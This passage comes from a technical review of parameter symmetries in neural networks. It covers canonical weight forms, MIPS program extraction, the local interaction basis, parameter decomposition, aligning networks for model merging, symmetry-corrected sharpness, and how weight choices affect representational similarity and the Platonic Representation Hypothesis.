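1. For each neuron, compute the length $a=\sqrt{\|w\|^2+b^2}$ of its incoming weights and bias, and the length $\|v\|$ of its outgoing weights.
2. If either length is zero, the neuron contributes at most a constant or nothing at all. Remove it, adding any constant to the next bias.
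3. Otherwise, multiply $w$ and $b$ by $c=\sqrt{\|v\|/a}$ and divide $v$ by $c$. Both sides now have length $\sqrt{a\|v\|}$.
4. Sort the neurons by this common length.

For example, a neuron with $w=3$, $b=4$ and $v=0.2$ has $a=5$ and $c=0.2$. It becomes $w=0.6$, $b=0.8$ and $v=1$, so $(w, b)$ and $v$ both have length 1.

In a deep network, the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next, so balancing one layer changes the balance of its neighbours. Sweeping through the layers repeatedly solves this. Each step rescales one neuron by the factor that minimises the sum of all squared weights. This sum is a convex function of the logarithms of the factors, so the sweeps cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

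An attention head without rotary encoding needs a singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation:

1. Compute $W_Q^\top W_K=A\Sigma B^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ have orthonormal columns and $\Sigma$ is diagonal, with one entry per head dimension in decreasing order.
2. Replace the query matrix by $\Sigma^{1/2}A^\top$ and the key matrix by $\Sigma^{1/2}B^\top$.
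3. Do the same for $W_OW_V=A'\Sigma'B'^\top$, with $W_V=\Sigma'^{1/2}B'^\top$ and $W_O=A'\Sigma'^{1/2}$.

Now $W_QW_Q^\top$ and $W_KW_K^\top$ both equal $\Sigma$, so the conserved matrix is zero. Each query coordinate is also paired with exactly one key coordinate. Both heads in the $2\times2$ example now have $W_Q=W_K=\begin{pmatrix}1.732&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$. The sign of each pair remains free, as does a rotation among pairs with equal singular values.

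The planes in a head with rotary encoding must stay separate, so one can only scale each query plane to the size of its key plane and fix one angle per plane, for instance by making the plane's two query rows perpendicular.

A balanced form is unique or nearly unique, but it may not be understandable. Singular vectors are perpendicular by construction, while the features an attention head detects need not be. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) lists several earlier attempts to interpret weights through singular value decomposition, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes such methods as limited in interpretability.

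### From a hidden state to a Python program

Canonical forms have had their clearest success with small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built MIPS, a system that trains such a network on an algorithmic task and automatically converts it into a Python program.

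MIPS first looks for the smallest network that does the task perfectly, trying five random seeds for each size. It then simplifies the network. If the hidden state follows a linear rule, the network computes

$$h_t=Wh_{t-1}+Vx_t+b,\qquad y_t=G(Uh_t+c)$$

for some function $G$. For any invertible matrix $A$, one can replace $h$ by $Ah$, provided that $W$ becomes $AWA^{-1}$, $V$ becomes $AV$, $b$ becomes $Ab$ and $U$ becomes $UA^{-1}$. The outputs stay the same, and five operations use this freedom or otherwise tidy the weights:

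1. *Whitening* rescales the hidden state so that it varies equally in all directions. This only makes the next step numerically safer.
2. *Jordan normal form* makes $W$ as close to diagonal as possible, so that few hidden coordinates affect each other.
3. *The Toeplitz step* uses the changes of basis that leave the Jordan form alone to simplify $V$, the weights through which the input enters.
4. *De-biasing* moves constants out of the hidden state into the output bias where possible.
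5. *Quantisation* rounds weights within 0.01 of an integer to that integer.

To see what a change of basis can do, take a network that should output the sum of the last two numbers. Suppose that training produced

$$a'=a-b+2x,\qquad b'=a-b+x,\qquad y=b',$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the hidden coordinates and a prime marks their new values. From $a=b=0$, the inputs 3 and 5 give first $(6,3)$ and then $(13,8)$, so the output is 8, as it should be. It isn't obvious why.

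The input enters along $V=(2,1)$. One application of $W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$ takes this direction to $(1,1)$, and a second takes it to zero. The network therefore forgets each input after two steps. Using $(2,1)$ and $(1,1)$ as the new axes gives the coordinates $p=a-b$ and $q=2b-a$, and the rule becomes

$$p'=x,\qquad q'=p,\qquad y=p'+q'.$$

The hidden state stores just the last two inputs. Michaud and colleagues show the same effect for the sum of the last five numbers. The extracted program contains lines like `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480` before the simplification, and afterwards it passes each number along a row of five variables and adds them up.

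After simplifying the network, MIPS looks for whole numbers in the hidden states. For example, if the states in one dimension are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, and the states are $1.5\times\{1,2,4,5\}+0.2$. In several dimensions the states form a slanted grid, and MIPS finds its axes in a similar way. If the states instead form $2^b$ clusters, MIPS treats them as $b$ bits and tries every labelling. This turns the network into lookup tables, and a search then finds short formulas for them.

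MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model when the researchers ran the test in January 2024, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is now only of historical interest, and the conditions were unequal. GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts, each with lists of ten numbers, while MIPS trained networks on large batches of examples. The researchers had also dropped every task on which their recurrent networks fell short of perfect accuracy. The useful finding was that a network trained only on examples can yield a program that a language model of the time failed to write. On binary addition, MIPS rediscovered the carrying method, and the researchers formally verified that the program adds any two binary numbers.

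Some failures came from networks whose hidden states were too noisy or too nonlinear to fit a clean grid. Others, such as those on finding the most frequent number so far, came from networks that store continuous quantities. Changing the basis doesn't help if the network isn't a machine with discrete states. Michaud and colleagues say that the simplification sometimes determined whether MIPS succeeded, so the 32 solutions are due partly to symmetry, and otherwise to the search for small networks and the discreteness of the tasks. They left transformers and floating-point variables to future work.

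### The local interaction basis

Larger networks rarely have hidden states that form a tidy grid, but one can still ask for a standard set of coordinates. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned the earlier proposal of an interaction basis into a working method. They start at the last layer and move backwards. At each layer, they

1. collect the activations on a dataset and find their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which they vary most;
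2. drop the directions with almost no variation and rescale the others to variance 1;
3. compute the gradient of every feature in the next layer with respect to every remaining direction, on every data point;
4. rotate the coordinates to the singular vectors of all these gradients, drop the directions that hardly affect the next layer, and scale each of the others by its effect.

The first two steps remove most of the arbitrariness. Multiplying all the activations by an invertible matrix and undoing it in the next layer would change the rescaled activations only by a rotation. The last step fixes that rotation, apart from signs and ties. The result is a canonical form for the activations, but it depends on the dataset.

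Bushnaq and colleagues compared their basis with plain principal components, which ignore what later layers use. They tested both on five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, a task whose solution is well understood. Their basis was better at discarding irrelevant directions. In the middle layer they counted about 3 irrelevant features over the five models, against about 14 for principal components. The features were not clearly easier to interpret. The usual solution uses a few frequencies, and ideally each feature would contain only one. By this measure the new basis did much better in one model, slightly worse in another and equally well in the other three.

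The results were stronger for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. All five networks needed fewer connections between features in every layer to keep their accuracy. The method also found one direction per layer that separated animals from vehicles. In the final layer, this direction alone separated the two groups almost as well as the whole network did (0.932 against 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the researchers set the value along this direction to its average for the correct group, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is unsurprising because the intervention uses information about the correct answer, but the result supports their interpretation of the direction.

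The method did not help much with language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others had no clear meaning. Principal components were about as easy to interpret. The new basis needed slightly fewer connections in some layers, but the graphs were still too dense to read. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method in its current form is not applicable to large language models.

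A likely reason is their stated assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Many researchers think that language models use superposition, storing far more features than dimensions as overlapping directions, with only a few active at once. If superposition is common, no change of basis can give each feature its own axis, because there aren't enough axes.

### Splitting the weights into simple parts

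Parameter decomposition drops that restriction. It writes the weights as a sum of many simple parts, possibly more than there are dimensions, and requires that only a few of them matter on any one input. The first version, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the compute by using rank-one matrices as the parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version, VPD, to a small language model.

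Each part of a query matrix has the form $p\,r^\top$. It reads the stream along $r$ and writes along $p$ into the head's query space. A small network learns to predict how important each part is on each input. Training then removes parts predicted to be unimportant, wholly or partially, and penalises any change in the model's output. The combinations of parts to remove are chosen either at random or to do the most damage.

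In VPD, a decomposition is scored mainly by how removing its parts affects the output, which hardly depends on the choice of weights within an orbit. If we apply a change $\Lambda$ to the query and key matrices, we can transform the parts in the same way, and removing any set of them has the same effect on the output as before. Only an auxiliary penalty on the size of the weights that the parts fail to cover depends on $\Lambda$. VPD therefore neither puts the weights in a canonical form nor multiplies the matrices together beforehand.

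Bushnaq and colleagues then read the attention layers through an invariant product. A query part $p\,r^\top$ and a key part $p'r'^\top$ add

$$(r^\top x)\,(p^\top R_\tau\,p')\,(r'^\top y)$$

to the attention score at distance $\tau$. Any change that preserves the head's scores also preserves this number. In the second layer of their model, one such pair is strongest at short distances and appears in several heads. Removing its query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended there strongly, while removing any other query part had little effect. Earlier researchers would have credited this behaviour mainly to a single "previous-token head".

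The paper also plots how much weight each part has in each head, as weak evidence that parts span several heads. These sizes are not invariant, because stretching a head's queries and shrinking its keys can make them larger or smaller, so only whether they are nonzero is meaningful. The removal experiment is not affected by this rescaling.

VPD found about 10,000 active parts in the model's 67 million parameters, and about 205 of these parts matter at a typical token. When the researchers allowed VPD between half and four times the original number of parts, it used roughly the same number each time, which suggests that it isn't dividing the weights arbitrarily. This is promising, but the description of the model is far from complete. Running the model on only the important parts raised its loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, a level the original model had reached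 after about 8 to 12% of its training. Longer searches for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant parts also broke the decomposition completely.

*Weights Read and Write Features* learns activation features and weight components together, so that each component can be described by the features it reads and writes. Rotating the residual stream rotates both the features and the weights, so it should not change these descriptions.

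### Lining up two networks

Canonical forms also make it possible to ask whether two training runs found the same solution. The usual test draws a straight line between two sets of weights, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and looks for a rise in the loss on the way. The loss barrier is

$$\max_{0\le t\le1}\Bigl[L\bigl((1-t)\theta_A+t\theta_B\bigr)-(1-t)L(\theta_A)-tL(\theta_B)\Bigr].$$

If it is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

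Symmetry can create a loss barrier between two networks that compute the same function. Let network A compute $|x|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and let network B contain the same two neurons in the opposite order. Averaging their weights gives both neurons an incoming weight of zero, so the average network outputs zero everywhere. On the inputs 1 and $-1$, with loss $\tfrac12(\text{error})^2$, the barrier is 0.5. Swapping B's neurons before averaging removes the barrier because the two networks then have the same weights.

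Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, gave three algorithms for finding such a reordering in real networks and used them to obtain the first barrier of zero between independently trained ResNets, on CIFAR-10. They argue that, allowing for reordering, trained solutions often lie in nearly a single basin, a region where averaging is safe, though they also give a counterexample. Merging more than two networks is harder. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the *Git Re-Basin* method for many models aligns each network to the average of the others, which may lie outside any basin. It proposes merging the networks in pairs instead.

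Transformers need more than reordering. Theus and colleagues measured these barriers between small transformers with six layers, trained from different random seeds:

| Alignment | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Text, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
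| Trained, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Weight matching compares heads through their query-key and value-output products, reorders the feed-forward neurons and rotates the residual stream to make the weights as similar as possible. The trained versions start from this alignment and adjust it to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint of the line. In the last row, the reorderings barely changed, and most of the improvement came from refining the rotation.

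The zero barriers are striking, but the procedure optimises almost exactly what the test measures. In the image models, whose stream has width 256, the rotation alone gives it 32,640 free parameters to adjust. None of these adjustments changes what either network computes, though, so the result still shows that the separate runs can share a basin. For text, the remaining barrier of 0.41 is small compared with 4.35 but not zero, and Tran and colleagues' failures on large datasets are a further reason for caution.

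Two networks can share a basin without having the same solution. For example, suppose the plain linear model $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ is trained on the single example from before, input $(2,1)$ with label 2. The weights $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,\,0.4)$ both fit it, and so does every point on the line between them, so the barrier is zero. But on the input $(0,1)$, the first model predicts 0 and the second predicts 0.4. Applying an explanation of one network to another therefore requires more evidence, for instance that the aligned heads have similar products, or that a component still works after being moved into the other network.

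### Sharpness and weight size

Flat minima, where the loss rises slowly in every direction, are often thought to generalise better than sharp ones. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that most measures of flatness cannot support this claim without modification, because the symmetries of a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes.

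The two-weight network $f(x)=uvx$ is enough to show this, since its largest curvature at a solution $uv=1$ is $u^2+v^2$:

| Weights $(u,v)$ | Largest curvature | Curvature in terms of $uv$ | Largest curvature for relative changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,1)$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $(10,\,0.1)$ | 100.01 | 1 | 2 |
| $(100,\,0.01)$ | 10,000.0001 | 1 | 2 |

All three networks compute $x$. The sizes of the weights are misleading in the same way. A compression method that deletes the smallest weights would remove $v=0.01$ from the last network, making its output zero on every input.

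The third column uses an invariant. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) extends this idea to larger networks by multiplying the weights along each path from an input to an output. A hidden neuron with two inputs and two outputs has four such products, but any three of them determine the fourth, as long as none is zero. That leaves three independent numbers, one fewer than the neuron's four weights, because rescaling the neuron accounts for one degree of freedom.

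The last column keeps both weights but measures every change as a fraction of the weight. Near $u=100$, a change of 1 then counts as much as a change of 0.01 near $u=1$. A third option is to balance the network first and then measure its ordinary curvature, which gives 2 for this example. Each correction gives equivalent networks the same value, but different corrections may rank non-equivalent networks differently, so researchers have to state which one they used.

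A correction also has to cover the architecture's full list of symmetries. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling single neurons can still change measures of flatness that allow for other rescalings. In attention, scaling is only a small part of the freedom. For small changes $dW_Q$ and $dW_K$, one measure of size that no $\Lambda$ affects is

$$\mathrm{tr}\bigl[(W_QW_Q^\top)^{-1}dW_Q\,dW_Q^\top\bigr]+\mathrm{tr}\bigl[(W_KW_K^\top)^{-1}dW_K\,dW_K^\top\bigr],$$

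which is the matrix version of measuring relative changes. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore took up the problem for transformers in their 2025 paper *Hide & Seek*, whose subtitle says that symmetries obscure sharpness and that Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, finds it. According to *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), recent work argues that meaningful sharpness in transformers requires a quotient, a space in which each orbit counts as a single point.

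Correcting for symmetry isn't enough to support the claim that flatter networks generalise better. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found settings in which some two-layer ReLU networks fail to generalise even though no others are flatter. Rescaling can't explain this, since a network that is flattest overall is already at the flattest point of its orbit. In some of these settings, networks trained by methods that seek flat minima still generalised, so something other than flatness must have made them do so.

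## When hidden activity reflects the choice of weights and not the computation

A parameter symmetry preserves a network's outputs but can change the activity of its hidden layers. Many researchers study only activations, but their results can still depend on the choice of weights. For example, researchers often compare how two networks, or a network and a brain, respond to the same inputs, and a parameter symmetry can change how similar the responses appear.

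### The similarity matrix

A hidden layer's responses to a list of probe inputs form the columns of a matrix $H$, with one row per neuron. The representational similarity matrix is $H^\top H$, whose entry for two inputs is the inner product of the layer's responses to them. To compare two systems, researchers often correlate the entries above the diagonal of one system's matrix, one for each pair of inputs, with those of the other's. The two systems can have different numbers of neurons, so neuroscientists can use this method to compare a network with brain recordings. They often read a high correlation as evidence that the two systems compute similar things.

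Reordering or rotating the hidden units does not change any inner product, but rescaling a single neuron does. Take $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and the inputs $A=(1,1)$, $B=(1,0)$ and $C=(0,1)$. Multiply the first neuron's incoming weight by $c$ and divide its outgoing weight by $c$:

| $c$ | Similarity of $A$ and $B$ | Similarity of $A$ and $C$ | Similarity of $B$ and $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
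| 1/3 | 0.11 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

All three networks compute the same function. $A$ looks much more like $C$ in the first network and much more like $B$ in the last. The nearest neighbour of $A$ also changes from $C$ to $B$, so the results of methods that compare only nearest neighbours can also depend on the choice of weights.

This problem also affects large networks. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) applied function-preserving rescalings to pretrained image classifiers and compared the activations before and after. Of the eight standard similarity measures that returned a value, none gave the score that identical networks should get. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of the best-known measures, is unaffected by rotations and changes of overall scale, but it can change when single neurons are rescaled. A measure unaffected by any invertible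 linear map would pass this test. But if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are probe inputs, such a map can turn almost any set of responses into almost any other, so the measure could not tell them apart.

### Adding, duplicating and scaling features

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, work out how much of the similarity matrix the function determines in a network with one hidden layer. They start from the fact that the matrix is a sum with one term per neuron,

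$$H^\top H=\sum_j v_jv_j^\top,$$

where $v_j$ lists neuron $j$'s activations on the probe inputs. They call this list a feature. Symmetries can change the sum in three ways:

- Scaling a feature by $\alpha$ multiplies its term by $\alpha^2$.
- Duplicating a neuron and sharing its outgoing weights between the two copies doubles its term. This works for any activation function, including those that allow no rescaling.
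- Adding a neuron with zero outgoing weights, or a group of neurons that cancel out, adds new terms.

Theiss and colleagues prove that every symmetry on their list, including the joint reversal of several ReLU neurons, acts on the features through these three operations and their inverses.

A ReLU neuron puts a crease in the network's function along its boundary. Several neurons can share a boundary, and the strength of the crease is then

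$$\beta_q=\sum_{j}\|w_j\|\,a_j,$$

where the sum covers the neurons on boundary $q$, $w_j$ holds a neuron's incoming weights and bias, and $a_j$ holds its outgoing weights. If $\beta_q$ is not zero, every equivalent network needs at least one neuron on that boundary. If it is zero, the function has no crease there, and an equivalent network can do without those neurons. The similarity matrix splits accordingly:

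$$H^\top H=\underbrace{\sum_\ell\gamma_\ell\,f_\ell f_\ell^\top}_{\text{essential}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\gamma'_k\,u_ku_k^\top}_{\text{auxiliary}}.$$

The function determines which boundaries appear in the essential part, although a neuron may fire on either side of its boundary if the linear terms still have the same sum. Rescaling can give the coefficients $\gamma_\ell$ and $\gamma'_k$ any positive values. The auxiliary part can contain any feature that a ReLU neuron can compute on the probe inputs.

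### Two solutions to XOR

In the XOR task, each of two inputs is $+1$ or $-1$, and the network must detect whether their signs differ. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLU neurons from random starts. Of these, 296 reached almost zero loss, and they fell into six types. In three types the output depends only on $x_2-x_1$, and in the other three only on $x_1+x_2$. With $u=(x_2-x_1)/2$ and $s=(x_1+x_2)/2$, one example of each family, scaled for easy arithmetic, is

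$$f_1=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u)-\mathrm{ReLU}(u+1)+\tfrac12,\qquad f_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(s+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-\tfrac12.$$

Both give $\tfrac12$ when the signs differ and $-\tfrac12$ when they agree, but they differ on other inputs. The correlation between their similarity matrices is $-0.03$.

We can add a third neuron to the first network that computes $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s+1)$, a feature from the second network. If its outgoing weight is zero, the output is still exactly $f_1$ for every $c$.

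| $c$ | Correlation with the original first network | Correlation with the second network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $-0.03$ |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

At $c=3$, the similarity matrix is nearly uncorrelated with that of a network that computes the same function, and almost perfectly correlated with that of a network with a different function. Theiss and colleagues report both effects for enlarged networks of this kind. They built these by applying symmetries to trained networks, so the example proves that such networks exist, but not that training tends to produce them.

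### How far extra neurons can shift the comparison

For ReLU layers, Theiss and colleagues prove that each additional neuron widens the range of correlations that networks computing the same function can have with a fixed reference matrix, until the range reaches a limit. This limit depends on the probe inputs and the reference matrix, but not on the function.

The range is widest when the probe inputs are affinely independent, which means that none of them is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights. Images typically meet this condition because they have many more pixels than there are probe inputs. Enough extra neurons then allow correlations arbitrarily close to 1 or $-1$ with any reference matrix, including one from brain recordings. A neuron can have any non-negative activations on such inputs, so it can fire on just two of them and increase the similarity of only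 that pair. One such neuron per pair, with a suitable scale and zero outgoing weights, reproduces the reference pattern up to a constant that doesn't affect the correlation. Scaling up all these neurons together then makes the original neurons' contribution negligible.

For $P$ probe inputs, this takes at most $P(P-1)/2-1$ neurons beyond the smallest network that computes the function. That is 44 for 10 inputs, 4,949 for 100 and 499,499 for 1,000. With many probe inputs, the guarantee therefore requires far wider layers than most networks have, but far fewer neurons can be enough. If the reference comes from another ReLU network with $L$ hidden neurons, $L$ extra neurons are always enough for correlations close to 1, even if the inputs are not affinely independent.

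If the inputs are not affinely independent, ReLU networks cannot match some references. For example, with inputs $-1$, 0 and 1, no ReLU network has a positive correlation with a reference in which $-1$ and 1 are similar to each other but not to 0. A ReLU neuron that fires on both $-1$ and 1 also fires on 0, with the average of the two activations, so the similarity of $-1$ and 1 cannot exceed the average of the other two similarities.

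### What the smallest weights select

The ambiguity can disappear if one compares only the networks with the smallest weights in each orbit, measured by the sum of all squared weights and biases. In these networks every neuron is balanced, so its squared activations are proportional to $\|w\|\|a\|$, which rescaling does not change. Auxiliary neurons increase the sum of squares without contributing to the output, so minimizing the sum removes them.

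For example, let $f(x)=4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. With the smallest weights, the first neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of 2, and the second has weights of 1. On the earlier inputs, the similarity of $A$ and $B$ is 4 and that of $A$ and $C$ is 1, the same ratio as the two coefficients in the function. In general, Theiss and colleagues prove that each essential feature, computed with incoming weights of length one, contributes to the similarity matrix with coefficient $\|\beta_q\|$, the strength of its crease. For the enlarged XOR network, choosing the smallest weights removes the third neuron, and the correlation with the second network returns to $-0.03$.

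The theorem has two conditions for ReLU networks. First, there must be an equivalent network of the given width that needs no auxiliary neurons and in which all the outgoing weights on a boundary point in the same direction. Second, the matrices $\beta_qw_q^\top$, where $w_q$ is the unit vector for boundary $q$, must be linearly independent. The triangular bump $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-|x|)$ violates the second condition. It equals

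$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),$$

and it also equals the same expression with $x$ replaced by $-x$. After balancing, both versions have the same smallest possible sum of squares. On inputs above 1, all three neurons of the first version fire, and in the second version none do. The function and the size of the weights together still leave two similarity matrices, and with six or more neurons they leave a continuous family.

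The result extends one from *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) for networks with two linear layers. If such a network learns the map $USV^\top$, written as a singular value decomposition, the smallest weights always give the similarity matrix $X^\top VSV^\top X$, where $X$ holds the inputs. Each input direction contributes in proportion to its singular value. The hidden units can still rotate, but rotation preserves inner products, so the linear case needs no further independence condition. Without the restriction to the smallest weights, the hidden responses are nearly arbitrary. In one demonstration, a network solved a hierarchical classification task perfectly while its hidden responses to the items formed the outline of an elephant.

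Braun and colleagues also ask why a brain or a network would use the constrained solutions. Performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs depend only on the function, so neither requires them. Robustness to noise in the weights also depends on which weights implement the function, because errors in the first layer's weights pass through the second layer's weights, and errors in the second layer's weights are multiplied by the hidden activity. For suitably scaled noise, the expected loss grows with $\|W_1X\|^2+\|W_2\|^2$. Minimising this sum also gives a unique similarity matrix, although a slightly different one, because it penalises the hidden activity instead of the incoming weights.

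They found a similar pattern in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons trained on MNIST. Adding useless neurons, duplicating neurons or rescaling them left the test error unchanged but made it rise faster when they added noise to the weights. Duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

### Whether weight decay gets close enough

In principle, weight decay determines which of the equivalent sets of weights a network ends up with. A network that minimises the loss plus a penalty on all squared weights must have the smallest sum of squared weights in its orbit at that width, because otherwise a symmetry could reduce the penalty without changing the loss. But training may stop well before it reaches such a minimum. If a neuron's outgoing weights stay at zero, its incoming weights receive no gradient from the loss, so only the decay shrinks them. At a decay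 strength of 0.0001, the training schedule of the VGG-16 experiments would leave nearly half of the neuron's accidental contribution to the similarity matrix.

Other parts of a training recipe can prevent the match. Many recipes exempt biases from decay, but the theorem includes them. Gradient noise pulls the weights towards equal gradients on both sides of a neuron instead of equal lengths. AdamW, the version of Adam used to train most language models, applies decay separately from the rescaled gradient, so training does not minimise the loss plus the sum of squared weights.

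The existing experiments do not show how much this matters. Theiss and colleagues trained their XOR networks with Adam on the loss alone. Braun and colleagues found that a ReLU network trained on MNIST from small starting weights had a similarity matrix organised by digit, which suggests that such training avoids the worst cases. But they leave open how training reaches a particular solution, and did not compare networks trained at different decay strengths with the predicted minimum.

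For a single ReLU layer, one can change the weights after training without changing the function the layer computes. One can merge neurons with the same incoming direction, remove any whose outgoing weights are then zero, and rescale the rest so that each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norm. If a conclusion changes when the similarity matrix is recomputed, it depended on the choice of weights, since the function is the same.

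Deeper networks are harder to analyze, because the theorems cover one hidden layer and do not include symmetries that span several layers. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their list of symmetries is complete. It is complete for one layer of ReLU neurons, since the creases of a function determine every $\beta_q$, and what remains is linear. But this assumes the networks agree on all possible inputs, and networks that agree only on the data can differ even more internally.

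In transformers, the standard symmetry of the residual stream is a rotation, which preserves inner products, so the stream's similarity matrix does not depend on the choice of rotation. Similarities among a head's queries or among its keys are much less reliable, because without rotary encoding any invertible matrix can mix their coordinates without changing the head's computation, provided the queries and keys are transformed together to preserve their dot products.

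### Do different models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and co-authors hypothesized that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if they have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data. Under this Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a language model that reads captions and a vision model that sees the matching pictures would arrange their inputs similarly.

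The evidence depends on how similarity is measured. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the reported rise in similarity with performance appears when one counts shared nearest neighbours, while Huh and co-authors found only a very weak trend with CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects the scores for the similarity expected by chance, and finds that most of the apparent agreement in overall geometry is an effect of width and depth, but that the agreement on local neighbourhoods remains. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about which inputs are related from agreement about the distances between them. Moderate rescaling of neurons changes distances but often leaves the nearest neighbours the same, so differences in the choice of weights could contribute to this pattern,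 though these papers do not establish that they do.

Symmetry weakens the proposed explanation that models converge because harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions. Theiss and colleagues object that networks computing the same function can have many different similarity matrices, and that wider networks allow more. If the models' matrices still agree, the data or the training process must have selected among equivalent weights.

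Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, describe a training process that selects aligned solutions. Their networks are stacks of trainable linear layers between two fixed invertible matrices, which stand in for the rest of a larger model. Two such networks may differ in width, depth and fixed matrices, and each may receive the same data after a different invertible linear transformation. Most solutions are not aligned, because an invertible matrix between two layers can distort the hidden responses without changing the output.

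In one model, stochastic gradient descent with a small step size searches for the lowest loss and, among the solutions that reach it, for the smallest average squared gradient. The second criterion selects a noise equilibrium on each orbit. At this equilibrium, the hidden responses do not depend on the fixed matrices or on the transformation of the inputs, up to a rotation and an overall scale. Every layer of one network then has the same similarity matrix as every layer of the other, apart from an overall factor.

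A two-layer network that learns to reproduce two independent inputs of equal variance, with equal noise on both labels, shows how this differs from weight decay. Network A receives $(x_1,x_2)$ and network B receives $(2x_1,x_2)$, and both must output $(x_1,x_2)$. The smallest weights give the similarities

$$x_1x_1'+x_2x_2'\ \text{ in A},\qquad 2x_1x_1'+x_2x_2'\ \text{ in B},$$

where the primes mark the second input of a pair. The smallest squared gradients give a multiple of $x_1x_1'+x_2x_2'$ in both. Small weights therefore make the similarity matrix unique for each network, but they do not make it the same in networks that receive the data in different units. This is why weight decay removes the ambiguity in the theorem of Theiss and colleagues but breaks the alignment in that of Ziyin and Chuang.

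Two networks trained by gradient flow from different starting weights generally end with different hidden responses, because gradient flow conserves the balancedness matrix between neighbouring layers. For the responses to align, training must take finite, noisy steps, which destroy these conserved quantities. Alignment also fails if the two networks learn differently transformed labels, if the remaining errors depend on the input, or if the loss is too sharply curved at the aligned solution for the step size.

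The theorem shows that symmetry and noise can produce convergence in principle, but the agreement it explains may not be very interesting. In the solution that Ziyin and Chuang derive, the layers between the first and the last match because they only rotate their input. The proof also covers only linear networks at the minimum of the modelled objective, and does not show that gradient descent reaches that minimum. Huh and co-authors measured CKA scores of around 0.2 between real models, whereas perfect alignment would give a score of 1.

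## Symmetries that networks learn from images, text and physical data

Moving the weights along an orbit can change the hidden activations but not the network's function. A learned symmetry, such as giving the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image, therefore holds for every setting of the weights on the same orbit.

### Families of neurons in an image classifier

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that classifies photographs. Convolution applies the same small pattern of weights at every position, so a feature that moves across the image produces the same response in a new place. Nothing in the architecture treats rotated, mirrored or recoloured features alike. Yet Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that many of the network's neurons are transformed copies of one another. For example, ten neurons detect curves,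 each at a different orientation, and other families of neurons respond to one pattern in different hues. In the middle layers, rotated copies become rarer and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right, become more common. This fits the training data, since dogs in photographs face both ways but are seldom upside down.

One can test whether such neurons detect the same feature by rotating images that activate one curve detector and checking whether the other detectors fire in turn. Ideally, rotating the image only reorders the family's activations, which is a form of equivariance.

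The weights between two such families repeat. Let $T$ replace each neuron by its copy one rotation further on. The pattern is then

$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)},$$

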